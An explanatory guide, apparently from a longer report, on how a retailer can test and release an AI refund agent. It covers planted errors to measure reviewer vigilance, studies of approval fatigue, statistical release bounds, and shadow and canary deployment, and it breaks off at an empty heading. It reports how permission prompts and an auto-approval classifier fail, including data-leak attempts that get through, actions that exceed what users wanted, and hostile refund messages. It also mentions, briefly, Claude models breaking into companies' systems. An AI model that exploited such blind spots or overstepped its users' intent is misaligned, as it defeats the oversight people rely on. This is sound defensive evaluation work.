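The planted refunds should resemble the agent's real mistakes, such as counting the 30 days from the wrong date, and the software must block the payment whatever the employee decides. Staff should know that the retailer plants errors, but not which requests are planted. Fifty planted refunds are enough to tell the two employees in the table apart, but not to measure either one's catch rate precisely. If staff catch 30 of the 50, their true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. Planting all 50 in one month would nearly triple the number of wrong requests staff see, which might make them more alert than usual. The retailer should therefore spread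 the planted errors over several months.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

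Habituation could explain the decline but not the low starting point. The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have assumed that nothing there could do harm. Several Claude models made the same assumption when they broke into real companies' systems. Developers would probably refuse the same command more often on their own machines. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic alternative.

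In the company's usage data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. The 39% suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch, since a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else.

### How developers review in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, held in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. Most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The developers set limits for the agent beforehand, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work.

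The developers also relied on four shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. They treated its plan as an accurate account of what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer said he had reviewed every line of a feature he released and that the lines "looked legit," but he hadn't known the programming language a month earlier.

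Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as sensible adaptations to more work than anyone can check, which seems fair. But passing tests don't reveal defects that the tests don't cover, and a reviewer who doesn't know the subject is less likely to notice them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an approver has to judge each step as an expert while remembering the agent's goal, plan and all its previous actions, and that current software isn't designed to support this.

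Approval prompts sometimes make effective review difficult. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, users had switched the prompts off, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session.

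Reviewers may also become less strict with time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code in these projects fell over the same months, so a general increase in leniency doesn't explain the rise.

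Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality. All the main agents received updates during 2025. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would also have approved more of it and commented less. Planting known errors in the code could also show which explanation is right.

### Making review easier to do well

The obvious response to fatigue is to ask reviewers to make fewer, larger decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites, divided its actions by risk. It asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

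Experimental support for asking users for approval less often is weak so far. In one of Yan's groups, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These users blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than users who had to review all 18. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about a full working day.

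Yan's third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were prompted about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the seven unwanted actions. Some of these participants joined after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is less reliable. Still, a manager at the retailer who writes "ask me about large refunds" may not examine them when prompted.

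Showing evidence beside the output should help reviewers catch errors they would otherwise miss. For each refund, the screen could show the delivery date, the amount paid, the customer's earlier refunds and the relevant sentence of the policy. The software should take these from the retailer's records, not from the agent's summary. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest telling reviewers which requirements the automatic checks didn't cover, but haven't tested this.

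The best results come from giving reviewers a second, independent answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's typical accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). It is unclear how much of the gain came from the traffic light, because everyone in that group also saw the accuracy figure.

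The retailer could copy this by having a model from another developer decide each refund from the same records, without seeing the agent's answer, and flagging the cases where the two disagree. Asking the same agent to check itself is cheaper, but it may repeat its mistake. Even two different models will agree on a wrong answer if the policy they both read is wrong.

Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, so that nobody handles too large a share of one agent's work, and having a second person check long runs of approvals, but they report no test of either measure. The retailer can also expect some long runs even when reviewers make no mistakes. If 97% of requests are sound, a perfect reviewer has about a 22% chance of approving the next 50 in a row.

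### Letting software approve low-risk actions

Anthropic's "auto mode" addresses approval fatigue by having software decide most permission requests. Fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. An AI classifier checks the rest. Its fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower step reconsiders those blocks. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

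Anthropic has published several error rates. The last row comes from a later version than the others.

| Actions tested | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Let it through | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Let it through | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Let it through | 11% |

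The 17% miss rate is probably the most relevant figure for other organisations, because it comes from real mistakes by a well-meaning agent. It represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also partly reflects a choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of these actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower step nearly eliminated the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through.

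In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A refund classifier could make the same mistake if it took a manager's message, "please sort this customer out", as permission for the agent to pay $400.

Auto mode also did better in live use, though this evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and people who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

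Simon Willison, a programmer quoted by Resilient Cyber, distrusts AI-based protection against prompt injection because it doesn't behave the same way every time. He prefers fixed limits on which files and networks an agent can reach. The retailer can follow his advice more easily than a software company, because refunds are far more uniform than programming commands. Ordinary code could approve any refund below $50 that goes to the original card after a successful identity check, and send the rest to staff. Those conditions limit the size of a loss but don't prove that the refund is due, so someone should still check a random sample of the approved refunds.

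### Rare requests and enough time

Defenders of human review can reply that most of this evidence concerns people who face frequent interruptions or have nothing at stake. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that sends a person five requests a day and another that sends 500. The person who gets 500 is clicking without reading by the three-hundredth routine approval, while the person who gets five still considers each request. On this view, reviewers can stop serious harm if they get few requests and have time to consider them.

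The reply is plausible and consistent with the cardiologists' results, but reviewers who aren't tired can still miss most errors. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, and Dissanayake's participants missed most of the hidden defects in a study with only six tasks. To do well, reviewers probably also need to know the subject and have the evidence available.

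Rare errors may be harder to catch because people have little reason to look closely after a long run of good work. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of this. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it could easily be a fluke.

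In practice, the refund retailer would send only large or unusual refunds to a short queue, where staff with experience of disputes decide them without a quota. The software should hold each payment until someone decides, even if a time limit passes. A short queue is harder to test. At five requests a day, planting one error a week gives only about 50 results a year, so the retailer would learn slowly whether its most important reviewers catch errors. It could learn faster from practice sessions with old disputes, but staff would know they were practising and would probably look harder than usual.

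## How much evidence justifies release

The retailer can test the refund agent on a few hundred requests, but after release the agent will decide 10,000 a month. Its live error rate may be higher or lower than in the test. A statistical bound shows how much higher the live rate could plausibly be, if the test cases are a fair sample of live requests.

The 300 cases in the sandbox plan aren't a fair sample, because the retailer chose them to find faults and has already used them to improve the agent. They include far more borderline requests and hostile messages than a normal month. For the release decision, the retailer should draw new cases at random from recent requests and have experienced staff agree on the right answers. Nobody should look at the results on these held-out cases while tuning the workflow.

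### When the test finds no failures

Suppose the agent decides all n held-out cases correctly. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 100 cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on an agent's failure rate is about 3%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 cases without a failure, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would have just under a 5% chance of completing them all without a mistake.

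*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work through network interfaces, uses the same rule and concludes that supporting a claim of less than 1% damage takes a few hundred runs in each test condition. Likewise, if the retailer wants this assurance separately for damaged goods, late returns and gifts, it needs 299 clean cases of each.

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that a trial didn't find. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to collecting such evidence, advises checking how thoroughly the trial's researchers looked for side effects. The retailer should likewise check how thoroughly its tests detect failures. If a model judge grades the cases and detects only 80% of failures, 299 apparently clean cases rule out failure rates of 1.25% or more, instead of 1% or more. If the judge detects only 48%, the threshold rises to about 2.1%.

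Demanding a perfect result also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of passing 299 cases without a mistake. The retailer can allow a few failures, but then it needs more cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing controllers that learn by trial and error, gives the figures in the second column of this table, and the other figures come from the same calculation.

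| Failures found | Cases needed to show a failure rate under 5%, with 90% confidence | Under 5%, with 95% confidence | Under 1%, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 77 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 105 | 124 | 628 |

### When 97% correct doesn't establish 95%

Suppose the agent gets 291 of 300 held-out cases right, or 97%, and the retailer wants 95% confidence that it is right at least 95% of the time. The result narrowly falls short. An agent that is right exactly 95% of the time would make nine or fewer mistakes in about 6.5% of such tests, which is too often to rule it out. The exact bound is the failure rate p at which nine or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

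P(at most 9 failures in 300 cases, given p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 5.2%

The lower bound on reliability is therefore 94.8%. One more correct decision would have raised it to 95.2%.

A common shortcut gets this case wrong. It subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the score:

0.97 − 1.645 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 300) = 0.954

This suggests the agent has passed. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends standard errors like this for tests with many questions, where they work well. But they rely on sampling errors being symmetrical, and with only nine failures the errors are slightly skewed. NIST's statistics handbook gives exact intervals for small numbers of failures, and any statistics package can calculate them.

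The agent may still be good enough, since the test only failed to prove that it is. An agent with a true accuracy of 97% has a 45% chance of passing a test of 300 cases. With about 650 cases and at most 23 failures allowed, its chance rises to around 80%.

The number of cases needed depends mostly on the gap between the agent's true error rate and the permitted one. Cho and Sun (2026) prove in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* that this number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the cases needed. In their simulations, a workflow with an error rate five percentage points below the limit needed 600 expert evaluations, while one that was one point below needed 16,300. Improving the agent before the test may therefore take less work than collecting enough cases to show that a barely adequate agent meets the limit.

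### Counting the reviewers as part of the system

So far the agent has had to meet the target alone, but the retailer plans to have staff decide some of the refunds. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test the agent and its reviewers together. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. The researchers work mainly at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

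In its simplest form, the agent finishes each case, and an oversight policy then either accepts the result or sends it to a person. Let c be the coverage, meaning the share of cases accepted without review. Let a be the agent's accuracy on those cases, and a_h the share of reviewed cases that end with the right decision. The reliability of the whole system is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h

If the refund agent decides 70% of requests alone and gets 98% of them right, and staff get 95% of the rest right, then

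R = 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.971

The system is right 97.1% of the time, which leaves 290 wrong decisions a month. Nobody reviewed 140 of these, and staff reviewed the other 150 but still got them wrong.

Reviewers can reach a 95% success rate while catching only 58% of the agent's errors. This happens if the agent is already right on 88% of the cases it sends them and they never overturn a correct decision. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes measuring separately how often reviewers accept a machine's errors and how often they change a correct output.

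READY turns the formula into a release decision in five steps:

1. Divide the cases at random into a development set and a held-out set.
2. Run the agent on the development cases and choose the cheapest oversight policy that reaches the target, preferably with a margin. If every review costs the same, this is the policy with the fewest reviews.
3. Freeze the agent, the policy and the definition of success.
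4. Apply the frozen policy to the held-out cases and calculate a lower bound on R.
5. Release only if the lower bound, and not just the estimate, reaches the target.

In step 2, the retailer can compare many policies on the same saved runs, because reviewing a finished decision doesn't change what the agent did. If staff can step in during a case, the retailer has to rerun the agent under each policy.

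Now suppose the target is 95% and the retailer has 300 held-out cases. The agent decides 210 of them alone and gets 206 right, so the exact lower bound on its accuracy is 95.7%. If the retailer assumes that staff get 95% of the other cases right, the lower bound for the whole system is

0.70 × 0.957 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.955

The policy passes. The retailer can also calculate the break-even reviewer success rate, the lowest value of a_h at which it would still pass:

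(0.95 − 0.70 × 0.957) / 0.30 ≈ 0.934

Before approving the release, the manager can now check whether staff decide at least 93.4% of these cases correctly.

The 90 cases are too few to make that check reliable. Suppose staff decide them and get 85 right, or 94.4%, which is above the break-even rate. With the agent's 206, that makes 291 correct decisions out of 300, the same result that narrowly failed earlier. The policy passed only because the calculation treated the staff's success rate as known exactly. Chatrath and colleagues advise using a lower bound for a_h too when it comes from data. Where it can, the retailer should have staff decide the held-out cases and count the results.

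### What failed in the clinical audit

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on 16 agent systems and 750 questions about hospital records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent had to find the evidence, apply the clinical definition, and answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". It also stated its confidence, and the policy sent answers below a chosen threshold to review.

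The researchers used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. The reliability target was 76%. No clinicians reviewed the answers. Instead, the researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% right.

| System | Accuracy alone, on development cases | Sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Break-even reviewer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
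| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review, which would be 960 extra reviews on 10,000 cases. The difference arose because Claude Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Both systems overshot the 76% target by different amounts, so a comparison at that target alone is rough. But the gap was wider at an 80% target, where GPT-5.4 needed review on 59.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 41.6%, so the choice of target probably doesn't explain it.

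GLM-5.2 was the only system that failed, although it was among the most accurate. Its estimate beat the target by 0.2 points, but its lower bound was 3.5 points short. It would have failed even with perfect reviewers, because they would have seen only 10.9% of the cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro passed only by sending every case to a person, so its 90% is the reviewers' assumed success rate. That left 14 of the 16 systems qualified to handle any cases without human review. One of them, GPT-5.6-Luna, would have failed if reviewers had been right 88% of the time instead of 90%.

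The published bounds also assume that a fixed share of cases is sent to review, although the method's description says this share varies between samples. This probably makes little difference here, because the agents' accuracy on accepted cases was close to the assumed 90%. The assumed reviewer success rate matters much more. Across 31 targets, the average share sent to review was 53% when that rate was 90%, and 76% when it was 80%.

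A stricter definition of success had a similar effect. About 22% of all runs contained a serious fault in procedure, some of them alongside a correct answer. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, the average share sent to review rose from 53% to 70%, and two more Gemini systems could pass only by sending everything to a person. GLM-5.2 now passed, because the harder standard forced it to send 44.8% of cases to review. (The appendix says that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 became undeployable under this definition, but its own table shows both passing, with 41.6% and 46.9% of cases reviewed.)

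A hospital would presumably want better than 76%. But because reviewers are assumed to be right 90% of the time, none of the policies could exceed 90%, no matter how good the agent is.

### Deciding which cases a person sees

The threshold works as long as an agent's confidence is generally lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The confidence doesn't have to match the agent's exact chance of being right. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The 16 systems ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, which is useful but not impressive, and their AUROC had almost no relation to their accuracy.

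The agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they answered that a case was medically ambiguous, their average confidence was 80%, but they were right only 34% of the time. The retailer therefore can't assume that refunds accepted at a 95% confidence threshold will be 95% correct. It has to measure accuracy at each threshold. Some models also report too few distinct confidence values for a threshold to be of much use. The Gemini systems gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, and no threshold can separate those cases from one another.

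A simple rule about the type of case may work just as well. Chatrath and colleagues tried a policy that sent every "indeterminate" answer to a person, whatever the agent's confidence. It needed slightly less review on average, 48.9% against 53.0%, because those answers were wrong more often. The researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The retailer could try similar rules on its development cases, such as sending every disputed delivery to staff, and combine them with the agent's confidence.

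A second model's approval is another possible signal. In Cho and Sun's case study, one model answered questions about company accounts, and a stronger one scored each answer and suggested corrections, for up to ten rounds. Cho and Sun tested six rules for releasing an answer after several high scores in a row. Four exceeded the 5% error limit. Even the rule requiring five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 had a 5.7% error rate. The two rules that required perfect scores stayed within the limit but released at most 1.3% of answers.

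Cho and Sun's own method checks 30 possible release rules against known correct answers, and requires stronger evidence for each because it tests so many. With 1,000 evaluations, it released an average of only 2.5% of answers because it could approve no rule in 27 of 30 repetitions. With 5,000, it released 24.2%, and about 1.2% of those were wrong. When it approved a rule, it nearly always chose the same one, so the extra 4,000 evaluations mostly helped prove that this rule was safe. On a harder set of questions, the rule had an observed error rate of 1.48%, but 800 evaluations were never enough to approve it at a 5% limit, partly because few of them concerned answers the rule would release.

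The retailer can avoid most of this burden by choosing one rule on development cases and testing only that rule on new ones. The test needs 311 accepted cases with no more than nine errors to show that fewer than 5% of the retailer's unreviewed decisions are wrong. This 5% limit is a useful second target alongside R, because reviewers' good results can otherwise offset poor decisions that they never see.

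### What breaks the calculation

All these bounds assume that the cases are independent, so repeated runs of the same case don't count as new cases. If the retailer counted 300 clean cases run eight times each as 2,400 cases, it would get a bound of 0.125% when the real one could be about 1%. Rerunning cases helps only up to a point. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Running each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of reruns can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

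Different requests may also succeed or fail together if they are related, such as ten complaints about one faulty kettle or five requests from one customer. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, so the test carried about as much information as one with a ninth as many independent questions. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. If the retailer's 300 cases come from 60 customers with five requests each, and ρ is 0.5, they carry as much information as 100 independent cases. The simplest solution is to sample one request per customer. Otherwise, the retailer can resample whole customers when it calculates the bound, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does.

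Retuning on the held-out cases is probably the most tempting mistake. The agent fails, and somebody reads the nine errors, adjusts the prompt and runs the same cases again. The new score may show only that the agent can now handle those nine requests. Using fresh cases for each test solves this, but each extra attempt still raises the chance that an inadequate version passes by luck. If the retailer tests five versions that are each just short of the target, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass.

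Luck also affects the choice of policy, because the cheapest policy that just reaches the target on development cases often did unusually well on them. Chatrath and colleagues required each policy to beat the target by five percentage points in development. With this margin, 95% of policies passed on the held-out cases, compared with 46% without it.

Checking results as they arrive and stopping when they look good creates the same problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks the results, and testing stops when it is low enough. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) applies a similar idea to a workflow that checks its own answer repeatedly before releasing it.

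No formula can correct for test cases that don't resemble live work. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain, and it still doesn't cover different kinds of questions. If the retailer tests only on refund requests from March, it learns little about the weeks after Christmas, when more requests concern gifts and the person complaining is often not the buyer. It can sample from a whole year, but the sample will still miss new products and new kinds of fraud.

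Fraudsters also try more than once. If each hostile message has a 1% chance of success, someone who sends 100 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task. In one example, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, this record supports the claim that its chance of finishing within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If it keeps its progress, the record supports the same claim for only 10 attempts. A fraudster who learns something from each refusal is more like the agent that keeps its progress.

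### Adding a severity limit

Reliability gives equal weight to every wrong decision, whether the agent withholds $10 or pays $400 to a thief. READY can therefore require a policy to meet a limit on severity as well as the reliability target. The limit can be a maximum probability of a specified disaster, or a cap on the average loss in the worst cases (conditional value at risk, or CVaR).

Suppose two versions of the refund agent each make 30 mistakes in 1,000 held-out cases. Version A loses $50 on each mistake. Version B loses $25 on 28 of them and $400 on the other two. Their reliability and total losses are identical, but in the worst 1% of cases, which is ten cases, A loses an average of $50 and B loses an average of $100. If the retailer has set a limit of $75 on this average in advance, only A meets it.

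As with reliability, the estimate alone isn't enough. READY repeatedly resamples the held-out cases with replacement, recalculates the tail average each time, and uses a high value among those averages as an upper bound. For version B this bound would be about $200, because some samples contain four or five of the $400 losses. Chatrath and colleagues also recommend reporting how many cases contributed to the tail, and recording the result as "insufficient evidence" when there are too few.

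Version A's bound would stay at $50, which shows a weakness in the method. Resampling can't produce a loss larger than any in the test, so an agent that makes a $5,000 mistake once in 2,000 requests will usually look safe after 1,000 cases. The zero-failure calculation better reflects the risk of rare disasters. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean cases, and that rate would still allow ten disasters a month. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes almost 30,000 clean cases.

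Few retailers will test that many, so they should prevent the worst failures in ordinary code. If the payment service rejects any refund above the order's value or to a card that isn't on the order, the retailer only has to test that the block works. This can't stop every expensive mistake, such as a full refund to the original card for goods the customer never returned. For those, the retailer can lower the limit on refunds the agent may issue without approval.

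### A release rule for the refund agent

The retailer should write its release rule before it sees the held-out results. This version is illustrative:

| Requirement | Evidence | If it isn't met |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and staff together are right at least 95% of the time | 650 random requests from different customers, with at most 23 wrong decisions | Send more cases to staff, or improve the agent, then test on new cases |
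| Fewer than 5% of unreviewed decisions are wrong | The exact bound for the accepted cases among the 650 | Raise the confidence threshold, then test on new cases |
| Hostile messages succeed less than 1% of the time | 299 different messages with no success | Fix the fault and write new messages |
| No double payments and no payments to the wrong card | Attempts to force each one, all of which the payment service rejects | Don't release |
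| The worst 1% of cases cost less than $75 on average | The upper bound from resampling the 650 cases | Lower the largest refund the agent can pay alone |

The last requirement would be judged on only six or seven cases, so the result is likely to be "insufficient evidence". If so, the retailer could limit the agent to small refunds while gathering more cases through a canary release.

A pass applies only to the version the retailer tested. If the retailer changes the target or the cost of a review, it can recalculate from the saved runs, but it needs new held-out cases to test a different review policy. If it changes how it grades decisions, it can regrade the old traces, provided they contain everything the new grading needs. If it changes the model, prompt or a tool, it has to repeat the whole test.

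## Releasing in steps

An agent that passes the retailer's release rule has decided only past requests. The retailer can see how the agent handles new ones before giving it all 10,000 a month. First, the retailer runs the agent in shadow mode, where it works on live requests but nobody uses its decisions. Next, the agent drafts decisions for staff to approve. Then, in a canary release, it decides a small share of requests alone, and the retailer later raises that share.

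| Stage | New evidence | Who bears the risk | Move on if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The agent's decisions on live requests | Nobody, except that the agent reads customers' details | The agent meets the release rule on fresh requests | Its accuracy is well below the earlier test result |
| Drafts for approval | What staff do with the drafts | Customers, when staff approve a bad draft | Staff catch most planted errors | Staff decide worse with drafts than without |
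| Canary release, 500 requests a month | What happens when the agent acts alone | About 500 customers | It makes at most 16 wrong decisions in 500 | It makes 34 or more, or pays the wrong person once |
| Wider release | Rare and delayed failures, and the effects of heavy use | A growing share of customers | Complaints and disputes from the last increase have had time to arrive | A serious failure appears, or errors rise above 5% |

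The numbers are examples, and published research offers little guidance on choosing them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in healthcare, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

### Shadow mode and silent trials

During this stage, staff decide each request without seeing the agent's answer. The agent can read real orders, but its refunds and emails go to the fake services from the sandbox. The main advantage is that the inputs are real, so they include this week's new products, unfinished messages and blurred photos that nobody thought to put in a test.

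Medicine has the best published record of this method, known there as "silent trials". *STEP* (2026), which describes a system for running these trials in pathology, defines one as running a frozen AI system on live clinical data without showing clinicians its predictions. It cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries.

One of these trials caught a failure that ordinary testing had missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. In testing, it separated obstructed kidneys from the others well, with an AUROC of 0.90. On 523 kidneys in the silent trial, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

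The researchers first suspected that the bad predictions came from differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more obstructions on the right side. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. Most of the problem came from the file format, because the model had been trained on JPEG images and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys. Clinicians never saw the bad predictions, so no infant's treatment depended on them.

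The second trial mattered because the researchers had used the first to repair the model. Likewise, if the retailer adjusts the agent during shadow mode, it needs fresh live requests to check the new version.

More recent language-model systems also lose accuracy on live data. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On past notes, it detected current side effects with an F1 score of 0.92. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. During three months of silent use on 884 live notes, the system scored 0.72 for current side effects. The live score combines three kinds of label, including how severe the side effect was and whether the doctor blamed the drug. This probably explains little of the drop,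 because the system had scored 0.92 or 0.93 on each kind in the earlier test. The researchers suggest that newer note templates and a wider range of patients lowered the score, though they didn't test these explanations separately.

Even in medicine, people disagree about how to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines exist and that some trials relied on measures with no clinical use. The retailer should therefore define a correct decision before its trial begins.

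This is harder for refunds than for some medical predictions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run on 1,052 hospital admissions, where researchers could compare each predicted length of stay with the actual one. The retailer has only its employees' decisions for comparison, and some of those are wrong. Suppose staff are right 95% of the time, the agent is right 97% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On yes-or-no decisions they will disagree in

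0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.97 ≈ 7.7%

of cases, and the agent will be right in 63% of those. If the retailer treated every disagreement as the agent's mistake, it would reject an agent that is better than its staff. An experienced employee should judge the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the agent, and also check a sample of the cases where they agree.

Live requests may include few hostile or unusual cases, so the retailer should add some. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* similarly requires stress tests on difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal, before a system leaves shadow mode.

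### What shadow mode misses

Nobody reacts to the agent's output in shadow mode. As with replayed past cases, customers don't answer its questions or argue with its refusals. The retailer also can't learn whether staff would read the agent's drafts.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies AI Consult, a tool developed by Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who may then change the decision or leave it. In January 2025 Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians and ran it in shadow mode for the rest, so it could compare the red alerts the first group saw with those the second group would have seen.

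The alerts were mostly sound, but at first 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda staff who watched clinicians at work found that alerts often arrived too late, because the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Penda made the software faster and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. That share then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. Shadow mode alone would have recorded good alerts but would not have revealed that clinicians were ignoring them.

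### Drafts for approval

Once staff see the agent's drafts, the retailer can track which ones they accept, change or reject. Any error that staff miss can now harm customers.

Those errors can be common. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 visits to 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024, apparently with an earlier version of Penda's tool. Physicians found actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of the harmful recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. Penda's own team had previously audited 100 visits with the earlier version and found no unsafe advice. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because if 7.8% of visits had harmful advice, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them less than 0.1% of the time. The tool may have changed, or the two sets of reviewers may have judged harm differently.

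Staff can also reject good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts from the later version of Penda's tool. The experts considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but in 72% of cases they judged the clinician's decision to follow or reject it to be unjustified.

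The retailer can copy Penda's comparison by hiding the draft on a random half of requests. If staff make fewer errors with drafts, the drafts help. If they work faster but make more errors, they are probably approving drafts without checking them, and the planted errors described earlier should confirm it.

### What 500 canary cases can show

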